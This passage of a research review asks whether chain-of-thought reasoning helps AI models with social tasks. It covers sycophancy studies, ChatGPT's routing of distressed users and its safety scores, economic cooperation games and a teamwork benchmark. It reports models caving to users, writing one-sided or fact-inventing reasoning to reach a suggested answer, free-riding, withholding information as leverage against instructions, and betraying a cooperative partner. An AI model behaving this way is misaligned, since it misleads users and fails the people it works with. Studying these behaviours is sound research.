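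These subjective results may overstate how much reasoning increases sycophancy. The researchers describe their baseline as the model's answer with neither reasoning nor a suggestion from the user. On the many subjective questions with only two options, the suggestion is always the option the model didn't choose at first. If reasoning alone would have changed the model's answer about reporting the colleague, the new answer matches the suggestion and counts as sycophantic, even if the user's opinion had no influence. Claude's jump from 1% to 22% could come partly from this. Comparing reasoned answers with and without the suggestion would show whether it does.

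The study also provides little evidence about trained reasoning models. Five of the six models tested are ordinary models that wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. The sixth, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, so even its "direct" answers involved some reasoning.

### Faulty arguments for agreeing

When a model still gave in after reasoning, its chain of thought often obscured this. On objective questions, the three open models' chains most often supported one answer before the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer.

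On subjective questions, the usual fault was that the chain listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks, as with the chain that covers the benefits of boundaries but omits the hospital. This is harder to spot than an arithmetic error because every sentence may be reasonable. Length, vocabulary and emotional tone hardly differed between chains written with and without a suggestion.

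Feng and colleagues call such arguments deceptive, but their evidence doesn't show that a model intends to mislead. They classified only the reasoning chains that ended in the suggested answer, so the results don't show how often a model argues just as one-sidedly for an answer nobody suggested.

The chains that avoided sycophancy also showed few visible signs of resistance, and most never mentioned the user's suggestion. The researchers estimated which answer the open models favoured at ten points along the chain and found that it often changed during the reasoning. A model's first reaction to the user's opinion therefore doesn't determine its final answer.

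### Longer reasoning is not a safeguard

Even if reasoning sometimes corrects sycophancy, longer reasoning may not correct it more often. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent relationship between the length of a chain of thought and whether the model gave in. The correlations were weak, positive in some models and negative in others.

The researchers tested five recent models on questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. After a model had answered correctly, a user asserted a wrong answer. The models accepted the wrong answer most often when the user simply stated it, 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% when the user claimed authority. The researchers did not vary how long each model reasoned, so the study can't rule out an effect of length. But it gives people no reason to expect that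 a higher effort setting will protect them from flattery.

Islam and colleagues tested whether correct reasoning would restore correct answers. They took cases in which a model had switched to a user's wrong claim under every kind of pressure, and replaced its chain of thought with the correct one it had written earlier, leaving the wrong claim in the prompt. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of the mathematics cases but only 31.4% of the pathology slide cases.

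The mathematics questions require several steps of working, so a correct chain largely determines the answer. A yes-or-no question about a slide depends more on how the model interprets what it sees, and models often changed that interpretation or deferred to the user. Advice about Dana is probably more like the slide questions, since it depends on how the model interprets three cancellations. The comparison is only suggestive, because all of Islam and colleagues' questions have correct answers.

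A model giving advice also has no picture to check, and it knows Dana only through someone who is angry with her. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how models reason about other people based on the user's account. Models tended to defer to the user's framing, which could damage their reasoning. For example, a model that accepts "excuse" as a neutral description of what Dana said has already made a mistake, and further reasoning may only add to it.

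### Relationship advice in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Typical failures included agreeing, after hearing only one side of the story, that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user, and helping people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

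Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with 15% on other topics). Across all topics, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%, compared with 9%). Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be empathetic and helpful and has only one side of the story. But the pushback may not have caused the sycophancy, since users may push back more in conversations where it is already hard to stay neutral.

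Anthropic tried to fix the problem through training. It wrote artificial relationship scenarios in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave Claude a large amount of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

In tests that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 had about half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 did not accept the user's conclusion. It replied that the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

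Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios. It also didn't compare Claude with thinking on and off. A direct test would give one model the same one-sided stories in both modes and have people judge the advice after also reading the other person's account. It should include stories in which the user is right, so that a model couldn't do well just by disagreeing.

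### OpenAI's decision to route people in distress

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking. It would do this whichever model the user had chosen.

The company's reasons were that reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and that their training in reasoning over written policies makes them follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better. This is reason to expect safer replies, but it doesn't show that a distressed person will find them more helpful.

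OpenAI later published scores for both kinds of model in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and its system card for GPT-5.2. "Instant" models are the faster ones. The mental health test covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

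| Replies within the rules (%) | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5 | 95.5 |

When OpenAI announced the routing, the thinking model was safer on both tests. A month later, the updated Instant model was far ahead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the default model recognises and responds to distress. Training aimed at these conversations raised the Instant model's mental health score by about 69 points, more than three times its original gap with the thinking model. GPT-5.2 Thinking also improved greatly on GPT-5.1 Thinking,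 although both models reason before answering.

In text conversations about self-harm, the thinking models still matched or beat the Instant model of the same generation. GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, scored 96.3% and GPT-5.2 Instant 93.8%. On a separate test that included images, GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking, 96.0% to 93.6%. After October, it may still have been sensible to send someone who writes about suicide to a reasoning model, but someone with delusions sent to GPT-5 Thinking would have got the lower-scoring model.

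These scores compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of thinking. GPT-5.1 Instant can also think before it answers without being told to. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models had handled badly, and language models graded the replies. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the emotional reliance test, but early measurements in real conversations showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence.

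### Complaints about tone and current practice

Users noticed the routing quickly. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said ChatGPT might switch mid-conversation to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive topics. Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the routing covered any sensitive or emotional topic, not just the "acute distress" described in the original announcement.

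If the user who missed the wedding sent one sad message, another model might answer it in a different voice before the familiar model resumed. The user could feel that the AI had become less sympathetic, even if the new reply was safer. Complaints about routing are weak evidence that reasoning makes replies cold, because the other model might not have been a reasoning model.

OpenAI has since put more effort into making its fast models themselves safe. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), that model runs at low reasoning effort, so the choice is no longer just between a model that reasons and one that doesn't. OpenAI tested it in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies. It followed the rules in 99.9% of replies on mental health, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.1 Instant. The rate also rose on self-harm, from 84.2% to 91.3%, but fell on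 emotional reliance, from 97.6% to 96.3%.

The card's section on mental health doesn't mention routing, so it's unclear from the card whether ChatGPT still switches models. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra replies more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in severe cases where the danger becomes apparent only from the wider context. Reasoning about the whole conversation should help in such cases, but comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

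### Empathy and safety over ten turns

Many users said that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o, and called them "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o and two models that reason before they answer, o4-mini and the small model GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, covering problems such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and attachment to a chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, and a language model scored all 2,100 replies.

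| Average score (1–10) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy stayed almost the same, but the newer models were better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-4o as cautious but prone to missing danger, and GPT-5-mini as alert to danger but inclined to say too much.

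The models differed much more within individual conversations than on average. When a 17-year-old revealed a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. But GPT-4o did better on panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

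When a user used guilt to seek unsafe medical advice, all three models gave in on the second turn. GPT-4o averaged 7.58 for advice safety in this conversation, compared with 6.46 for GPT-5-mini and 5.84 for o4-mini. The two reasoning models were therefore less reliable here, although o4-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising crises overall.

The empathy result doesn't show that users imagined the change. The rubric measures whether a reply recognises and validates feelings, which a model can do in a flat or formulaic voice. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences to appear. People who had lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT may not have been comparing it with GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's occasional moments of unusual insight, but they have no data on what users remembered, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied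 even more than GPT-4o's.

The first author's company also owns the scoring system, and the researchers have not yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the model's replies couldn't calm the person or drive them away. The models differ in size and training as well as in reasoning, so thinking may have contributed to the better crisis detection, the riskier advice, both or neither.

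## Cooperating and bargaining with others

Researchers mostly use economic games to study how models negotiate and work in teams. In these games, players earn points by cooperating with or exploiting each other. In early 2025, such studies produced some of the most striking evidence that reasoning makes models behave worse towards others. Later tests complicate that conclusion, and the newest ones suggest that more thinking can also make a model too accommodating.

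### The public goods game

Four players receive 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them into a shared pot, without knowing what the others will do. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing.

If everyone gives, the pot grows from 400 to 800 points and each player ends with 200. If nobody gives, each player keeps 100. If three players give and one doesn't, the pot grows from 300 to 600 and each player receives 150. The free-rider also keeps the original 100 points, so they end with 250.

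In general, a player who starts with *e* points and contributes *c* of them ends with

*e* − *c* + *m* × (everyone's contributions) / *n*

where *m* is the multiplier and *n* is the number of players. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 4, a player gets back only half of what they give. Keeping the 100 points therefore always pays 50 more, whatever the others do, although giving them would have brought the other three players 150 points between them. The same conflict between individual and group arises whenever *m* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*.

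### Less cooperation after a chain of thought

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) had GPT-4o play a single round of this game 100 times. It gave its points in 96% of the games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote a 15-step chain of thought. Most of the drop had happened by five or six steps. In a separate test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%. The request itself may have contributed to this, because asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong.

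They then compared models with and without reasoning in four model families. The table also includes two simpler games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, and any points given are doubled. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Without → with reasoning | Public goods: games in which it gave (%) | Prisoner's dilemma: games in which it gave (%) | Dictator game: average points given |
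|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |

Every number fell, but by very different amounts. Claude, the only model in the table tested with thinking both on and off, barely changed in the first two games. The other three rows compare separately released models, so differences in training could explain much of the gap. But thinking did make Claude less generous in the dictator game, and GPT-4o's drop after a chain of thought also happened within one model.

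DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. It gave away almost half its points when its partner had none, so it wasn't simply selfish. It kept its points when the partner also started with 100, perhaps because it favored an equal split over a larger total.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling the models in advance that the game would continue. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. These figures appear to be the group's gains on top of the points it received, since four players who always cooperate gain exactly 4,000 over ten rounds. Including the points handed out each round brings the totals to about 7,900 and 4,700, a much smaller ratio.

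In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. So a user whose assistant free-rides might do slightly better than others in the group, but worse than if everyone's assistant had cooperated.

### When the group can punish free-riders

People often sustain cooperation in groups by rewarding those who contribute and punishing those who don't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models that option in a 15-round game played by seven copies of the same model. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which was then multiplied by 1.6. Each token spent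 on rewarding another player gave that player one token, and each token spent on punishing a player took away three.

Each player ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody is punished, and with 40 if nobody contributes. In the table, free-riders are players who contributed five tokens or fewer.

| | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Free-riders (%) | Tokens earned per round |
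|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |

The three models at the top answer directly, and each contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama contributed as much as the human participants in an earlier experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens. Llama chose the group with rewards and punishments almost every time, while o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time. In one round, o1-mini wrote that free-riding was the best strategy for personal gain when there were no sanctions.

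However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, and its three rows are the only comparison of one model at different amounts of reasoning. Earnings fell, probably because players punished each other. At high effort, contributions of 12.6 tokens should have left each player with about 47.5 tokens (40 + 0.6 × 12.6), but players ended with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishments must have destroyed the rest. The high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview, while the other models had five runs each. Even so, the o3-mini results don't fit well with the claim that more reasoning produces more free-riding.

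### Newer models do not follow one trend

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, most of them newer, on 38 games. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

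Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, which reasons before answering. This fits the earlier results, but cooperation among Google's models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which also reasons. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Affonso also tested two models with and without thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time in both modes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% without thinking and 26.5% with it. These small differences suggest that switching on thinking matters far less than a model's training. They don't rule out an effect of reasoning, though, because the models without a thinking mode could also write out their reasons before choosing.

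These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its points in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, yet it was one of the least cooperative models in Affonso's study. Li and Shirado used a single round and told the model that future interaction was uncertain. Affonso used different payoffs and announced the number of rounds, usually ten, in advance. A cooperation rate from one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat people in general.

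A model's overall cooperation rate also may not show whether it responds to the other player. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected (chosen the selfish option), so it would be a good partner for someone who cooperates. GPT-5 Nano would be a bad partner for anyone, because it hardly cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%).

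*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of response more directly. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. A generous opponent always rewarded cooperation and often forgave selfish moves, while an extortionate one cooperated just often enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones. The older models, which answer without reasoning first, cooperated in 74% of rounds with generous opponents.

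Overall, the newer models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, no less than the older models did. In the harmony game, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones defected about 40% of the time, often because they were copying or guarding against the opponent.

But thinking before each move may not explain this. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game. The two generations also differ in many other ways. In addition, the researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision, but asked the older ones to do so only in a few separate runs.

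GPT-5.2 did show one sign of selfish calculation. It always betrayed a generous opponent in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. In that round, Claude always kept cooperating, and Gemini's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and facial expression. All three models reason, so reasoning about the end of the game does not by itself lead to betrayal.

### Is selfish play a mistake?

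Free-riding is the textbook answer in a single-round public goods game with strangers. Li and Shirado presented the game to models as a game with points, without mentioning any relationship with the other players or stating a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave no goal, and did so deliberately. A model that assumes it should earn as many points as it can, and therefore keeps its points, has reasoned correctly.

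But neither prompt tells the model to care only about its own points. The model can adopt that goal while reasoning. In one five-step chain that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o worked through the consequences of both choices, and its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model could just as well have assumed that it should increase the total points.

Human behaviour doesn't settle which reading is right either. In one-round prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate about 37% of the time, according to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites. That is roughly twice as often as o1 did in Li and Shirado's version, but far less often than GPT-4o did. If people are the standard, GPT-4o was too trusting and o1 was too selfish. These games are therefore good evidence that reasoning can change what a model does when its goal is unclear, but weak evidence that the model has failed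 to understand other people.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is a fairer test because it states the goal. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sharing carried no penalty, and a copy kept any information it shared. The prompt told every copy to cooperate and to maximise the group's revenue, so withholding information could not be a correct reading of the instruction.

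Even so, o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. The less capable o3-mini reached 50% of the program's total, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work. When a program made the requests and only the answering was left to o3, o3 reached 15%.

The models also wrote private thoughts before acting, and 39% of o3's mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. Yadav and colleagues found no such thoughts from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so the problem lies in how o3 understood its situation rather than in reasoning itself. A small payment for each piece of information shared nearly tripled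 o3's output, and an explicit instruction to send whatever others asked for raised it by 83%.

A model can score low on this test without being unwilling to help. In the normal version, without automation, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. The program asks for everything at once, which may have overwhelmed o3-mini. The evidence that o3 was unwilling to help is stronger, because it answered only 60% of requests in the normal version and wrote about leverage.

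*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gave models a goal, which was to maximise their long-term rewards. Copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time, so lasting cooperation would have brought higher rewards than mutual defection. In 18 of 28 model-game combinations, cooperation fell as the models saw more of the game's history.

Removing the chain of thought often reduced this decline in cooperation. With 80 past rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in one game when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it used a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues chose that game as an example because Llama did worst in it. In the other three games, Llama cooperated 100% of the time even with a chain of thought. When cooperation was low, the chains often listed the other side's past defections, which made retaliation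 easier to justify.

The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on chains of thought that looked ahead to future rounds. When it could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game. Cooperation also rose in three games it wasn't trained on, including from 35% to 100% in a game about trust. The model still reasoned before every move, so what a model reasons about seems to matter more than whether it reasons. The training may also have simply taught it to cooperate, since 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice.

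The same problem could arise with a companion chatbot that remembers a year of conversations. If it reasons about a new complaint by reviewing every past argument, it may respond more defensively than if it focused on what would help it and the user get along tomorrow. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues tested only games between models.

### Testing models as teammates

Most real cooperation involves talking, and a model may have to notice that someone needs help before it can decide whether to give it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested this with the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, published in November 2026. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who built the role-play test FURINA.) It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork. Three of these matter most here:

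- **Emotional intelligence:** a teammate who knows an important fact gets upset and withdraws, and the model has to notice, respond to the concern and bring them back into the work.
- **Initiative:** something needs doing that is nobody's job, such as helping a struggling colleague, and nobody asks the model to do it.
- **Handling conflict:** a teammate pushes for their own way of dividing something and threatens to leave, while the model's instructions are to find the deal with the highest combined score for both sides.

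The difficult teammate follows a script of fixed lines. Other language models classify each message from the tested model, for example as an objection or as agreement, and the classification determines the teammate's next line. Every tested model therefore faces the same problem, but the teammate still reacts to what the model does. Other members of the team are live models.

Each task has three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it works with a scripted teammate that behaves well. In the third, which the researchers run three times, the teammate causes the problem. A task counts towards a model's score only if the model can solve it alone, which helps to separate poor teamwork from a lack of ability.

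Wu and colleagues tested six models at a light reasoning setting, which they call the default, and at high effort. This compares each model with itself, but it doesn't show what would happen with no reasoning.

| Score (0–100), default → high effort | Emotional intelligence | Initiative | Handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 → 71 | 73 → 98 | 30 → 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 → 51 | 87 → 97 | 16 → 13 |
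| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 → 47 | 80 → 98 | 19 → 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 → 59 | 72 → 90 | 8 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 → 31 | 55 → 61 | 15 → 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 → 18 | 52 → 27 | 10 → 9 |

Across the six models, high effort added an average of 6.9 points for emotional intelligence and 8.4 for initiative. Both averages are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gains vary widely between models. Three models account for most of the gain in emotional intelligence. The average for initiative includes a large loss for Kimi, and without it the gain would be about 15 points.

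Code scores emotional intelligence by checking whether the team reached the right result, which usually depends on the upset teammate sharing what they know. A kind message that doesn't get them to cooperate again doesn't earn the point. The score is therefore closer to a test of applied cognitive empathy, and it doesn't measure warmth.

More thinking probably helps with these two skills because models usually fail by not noticing the problem. Across 19 models, only 12% to 20% of failures in emotional intelligence, initiative and sharing information came after the model had shown any sign of noticing the problem. In one initiative task, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, and a colleague on leave has a large order planned for that day. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and protected only its own orders. GPT-6 Astra found the colleague's order in the team's queue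 and placed it before the increase.

### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro got worse

At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro's initiative score fell by 25.7 points. It wrote 26% more text per run but made 54 tool calls per run on these tasks, down from 89. It therefore read less of the shared files and messages, which contained the unclaimed problems. In its failed high-effort runs, it never mentioned the problem.

Extra thinking can hurt if it replaces looking things up or asking. But of the six models, only Kimi lost points on initiative, so this does not usually happen at high effort.

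### Giving in during a conflict

All six models scored 0.3 to 11.7 points lower on handling conflict at high effort than at the default setting, because they gave in more often. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at the default setting and 96% at high effort. Wu and colleagues paired runs of the same task at the two settings for all six models, and found 66 pairs in which the model gave in only at high effort and 37 in which it gave in only at the default.

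In this experiment, more reasoning made models more likely to accept what a demanding teammate wanted, which resembles the sycophancy that models show towards users. This is almost the opposite of o1's behavior in the public goods game, where it kept its points rather than share them with strangers. The models and instructions differ too much to say what caused the reversal, but the two results together show that reasoning doesn't always make models selfish.

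The lower conflict score may also exaggerate the harm. In one task, two groups divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points to the two groups combined. The other group's leader threatened to walk away, and Claude accepted a split worth 37 points.

The benchmark gives a run 1 point if it meets all the criteria, including getting the best deal. A run gets 0.5 if the model holds firm without full success, and 0 if the model gives in. Claude gave in and accepted a deal worth about 95% of the maximum, so it scored 0. It would have scored 0.5 if it had refused and the talks had collapsed.

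Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and also report how good the deals were. When a model gave in and reached an agreement, the two sides together got 93% of the possible points. When a model held firm without full success but still reached an agreement, they got 92%. But models that gave in reached an agreement in 97% of runs, compared with 61% for those that held firm. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, giving in produced about 90% of the possible points on average (0.97 × 0.93) and holding firm about 56% (0.61 × 0.92). The tasks and models in the two groups of runs may differ, so this doesn't prove that giving in was the better choice in any particular negotiation.

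Which models look good also depends on the measure. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, has the best conflict score (53), but its negotiations produced only 67% of the possible points. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 19 for conflict, yet its negotiations produced 95%. The researchers calculated these outcomes only for the default setting, so the extra concessions at high effort may have lost the two sides very few points.

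But combined points can hide a bad deal for one side. Suppose the user who missed the wedding and the sister each have an assistant, and the two assistants must divide a £200 bill for the unused hotel room. The sister's assistant threatens to end the talks unless the user pays everything, and the user's assistant agrees. The combined cost is still £200, so a measure of joint outcomes would show no loss, but the user pays £100 more than with an even split. Models in the benchmark were told to seek the best result for both sides together, so we can't tell from it whether more thinking would also make an assistant give in when it represents only one person.

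## Why gains in formal reasoning may not carry over

Reasoning before answering has raised scores in mathematics and programming so reliably that developers now build it into most of their best models. On tasks about people, it has helped a lot with nested beliefs (what one person thinks another believes) and somewhat with emotions, but in some conversations and negotiations it has made no difference or worsened the results. This difference could have several causes, which would need different remedies.

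*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, from informal reasoning, the intuitive judgement people use in everyday life. The paper attributes models' weakness at understanding minds and emotions to their architecture, training and lack of a body. Those causes may be real, but they would limit a model whether or not it wrote a chain of thought. To explain the uneven gains, we need to know how the chain, or the training behind it, works differently when the subject is a person.

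### What prompted reasoning could do in 2024

The idea that reasoning mainly helps with formal tasks comes largely from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. A chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

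They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On SiQA, a test of common sense about social situations, chain of thought made little or no difference. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

To find out why step-by-step reasoning helps with formal problems, Sprague and colleagues split the work into two stages. In planning, the model turns a word problem into a short program or a set of logical statements. In execution, it works out the answer from them. Most of the improvement came from executing the plan step by step, while planning and then answering at once gave only part of it. A conventional program usually executed the plan better than the model did.

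If this is all a chain of thought does, it would do little to help a model respond to the user who missed the wedding. Once the model has listed what the message reveals, there is nothing to calculate. Nested beliefs do require calculation, because the model has to go through the events and update who knows what. That would explain why reasoning helps so much with them, and why HopTrace, which leaves the last stage to a program, does even better.

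The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its models reasoned because a prompt asked them to, and most of its tests had short or multiple-choice answers. In its one test with long, free-form answers, planning the answer first brought only a mild improvement. Since then, thinking modes have raised emotion-labeling scores on both PERSO and GoEmotions, although neither task requires calculation. Carrying out formal steps therefore explains much of the early pattern but not all of the later results.

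### Steps that a model cannot check

A model solving an equation can check its answer by substituting it back in. It has no such check for an inference about a person, such as "the sister is punishing the user", so a mistake there might go uncorrected and distort the reasoning that follows.

Suppose each step is right 95% of the time and the answer depends on 20 steps. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model can check its work and fixes four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time and the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If this is right, reasoning should help least where steps are hardest to check, and long chains of reasoning about people should go wrong sooner than long chains about algebra.

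Researchers disagree about this mechanism even for formal tasks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which accumulating errors explain why accuracy rises and then falls as chains grow longer. In that account, the error rate depends on each step's difficulty. The paper proposes that the cause is instead a limit on attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier text. If so, the length of a chain could matter more than whether its steps are about people.

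Some results from tasks about people fit the idea that errors in reasoning go unchecked. For example, grading every step of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about sarcasm did not help to pick out better predictions.

But in PERSO, thinking helped the larger models most on emotions and slightly lowered their scores on beliefs, even though annotators agreed least about emotions, which should have made those steps the hardest to check.

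The calculation also assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer, which is rarely true of a supportive reply. Such a reply might draw on the illness, the six weeks of silence and the unanswered question about the mother, and a wrong guess about one of them would spoil only part of it. When the CARE researchers removed any one of the four parts of their model's reasoning, its choice of strategy barely got worse. The assumption fits questions about nested beliefs much better, because every layer can matter, but those are the questions on which reasoning has helped most.

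### Training towards one right answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually trains a model to reach one particular answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes evidence that this training narrows the range of answers a model gives. The trained model is more often right on the first attempt, but the original model catches up when given many attempts. This narrowing does no harm when a problem has one solution, but there are many good ways to write a message to an estranged sister. A model trained to find a single correct answer might write a generic one.

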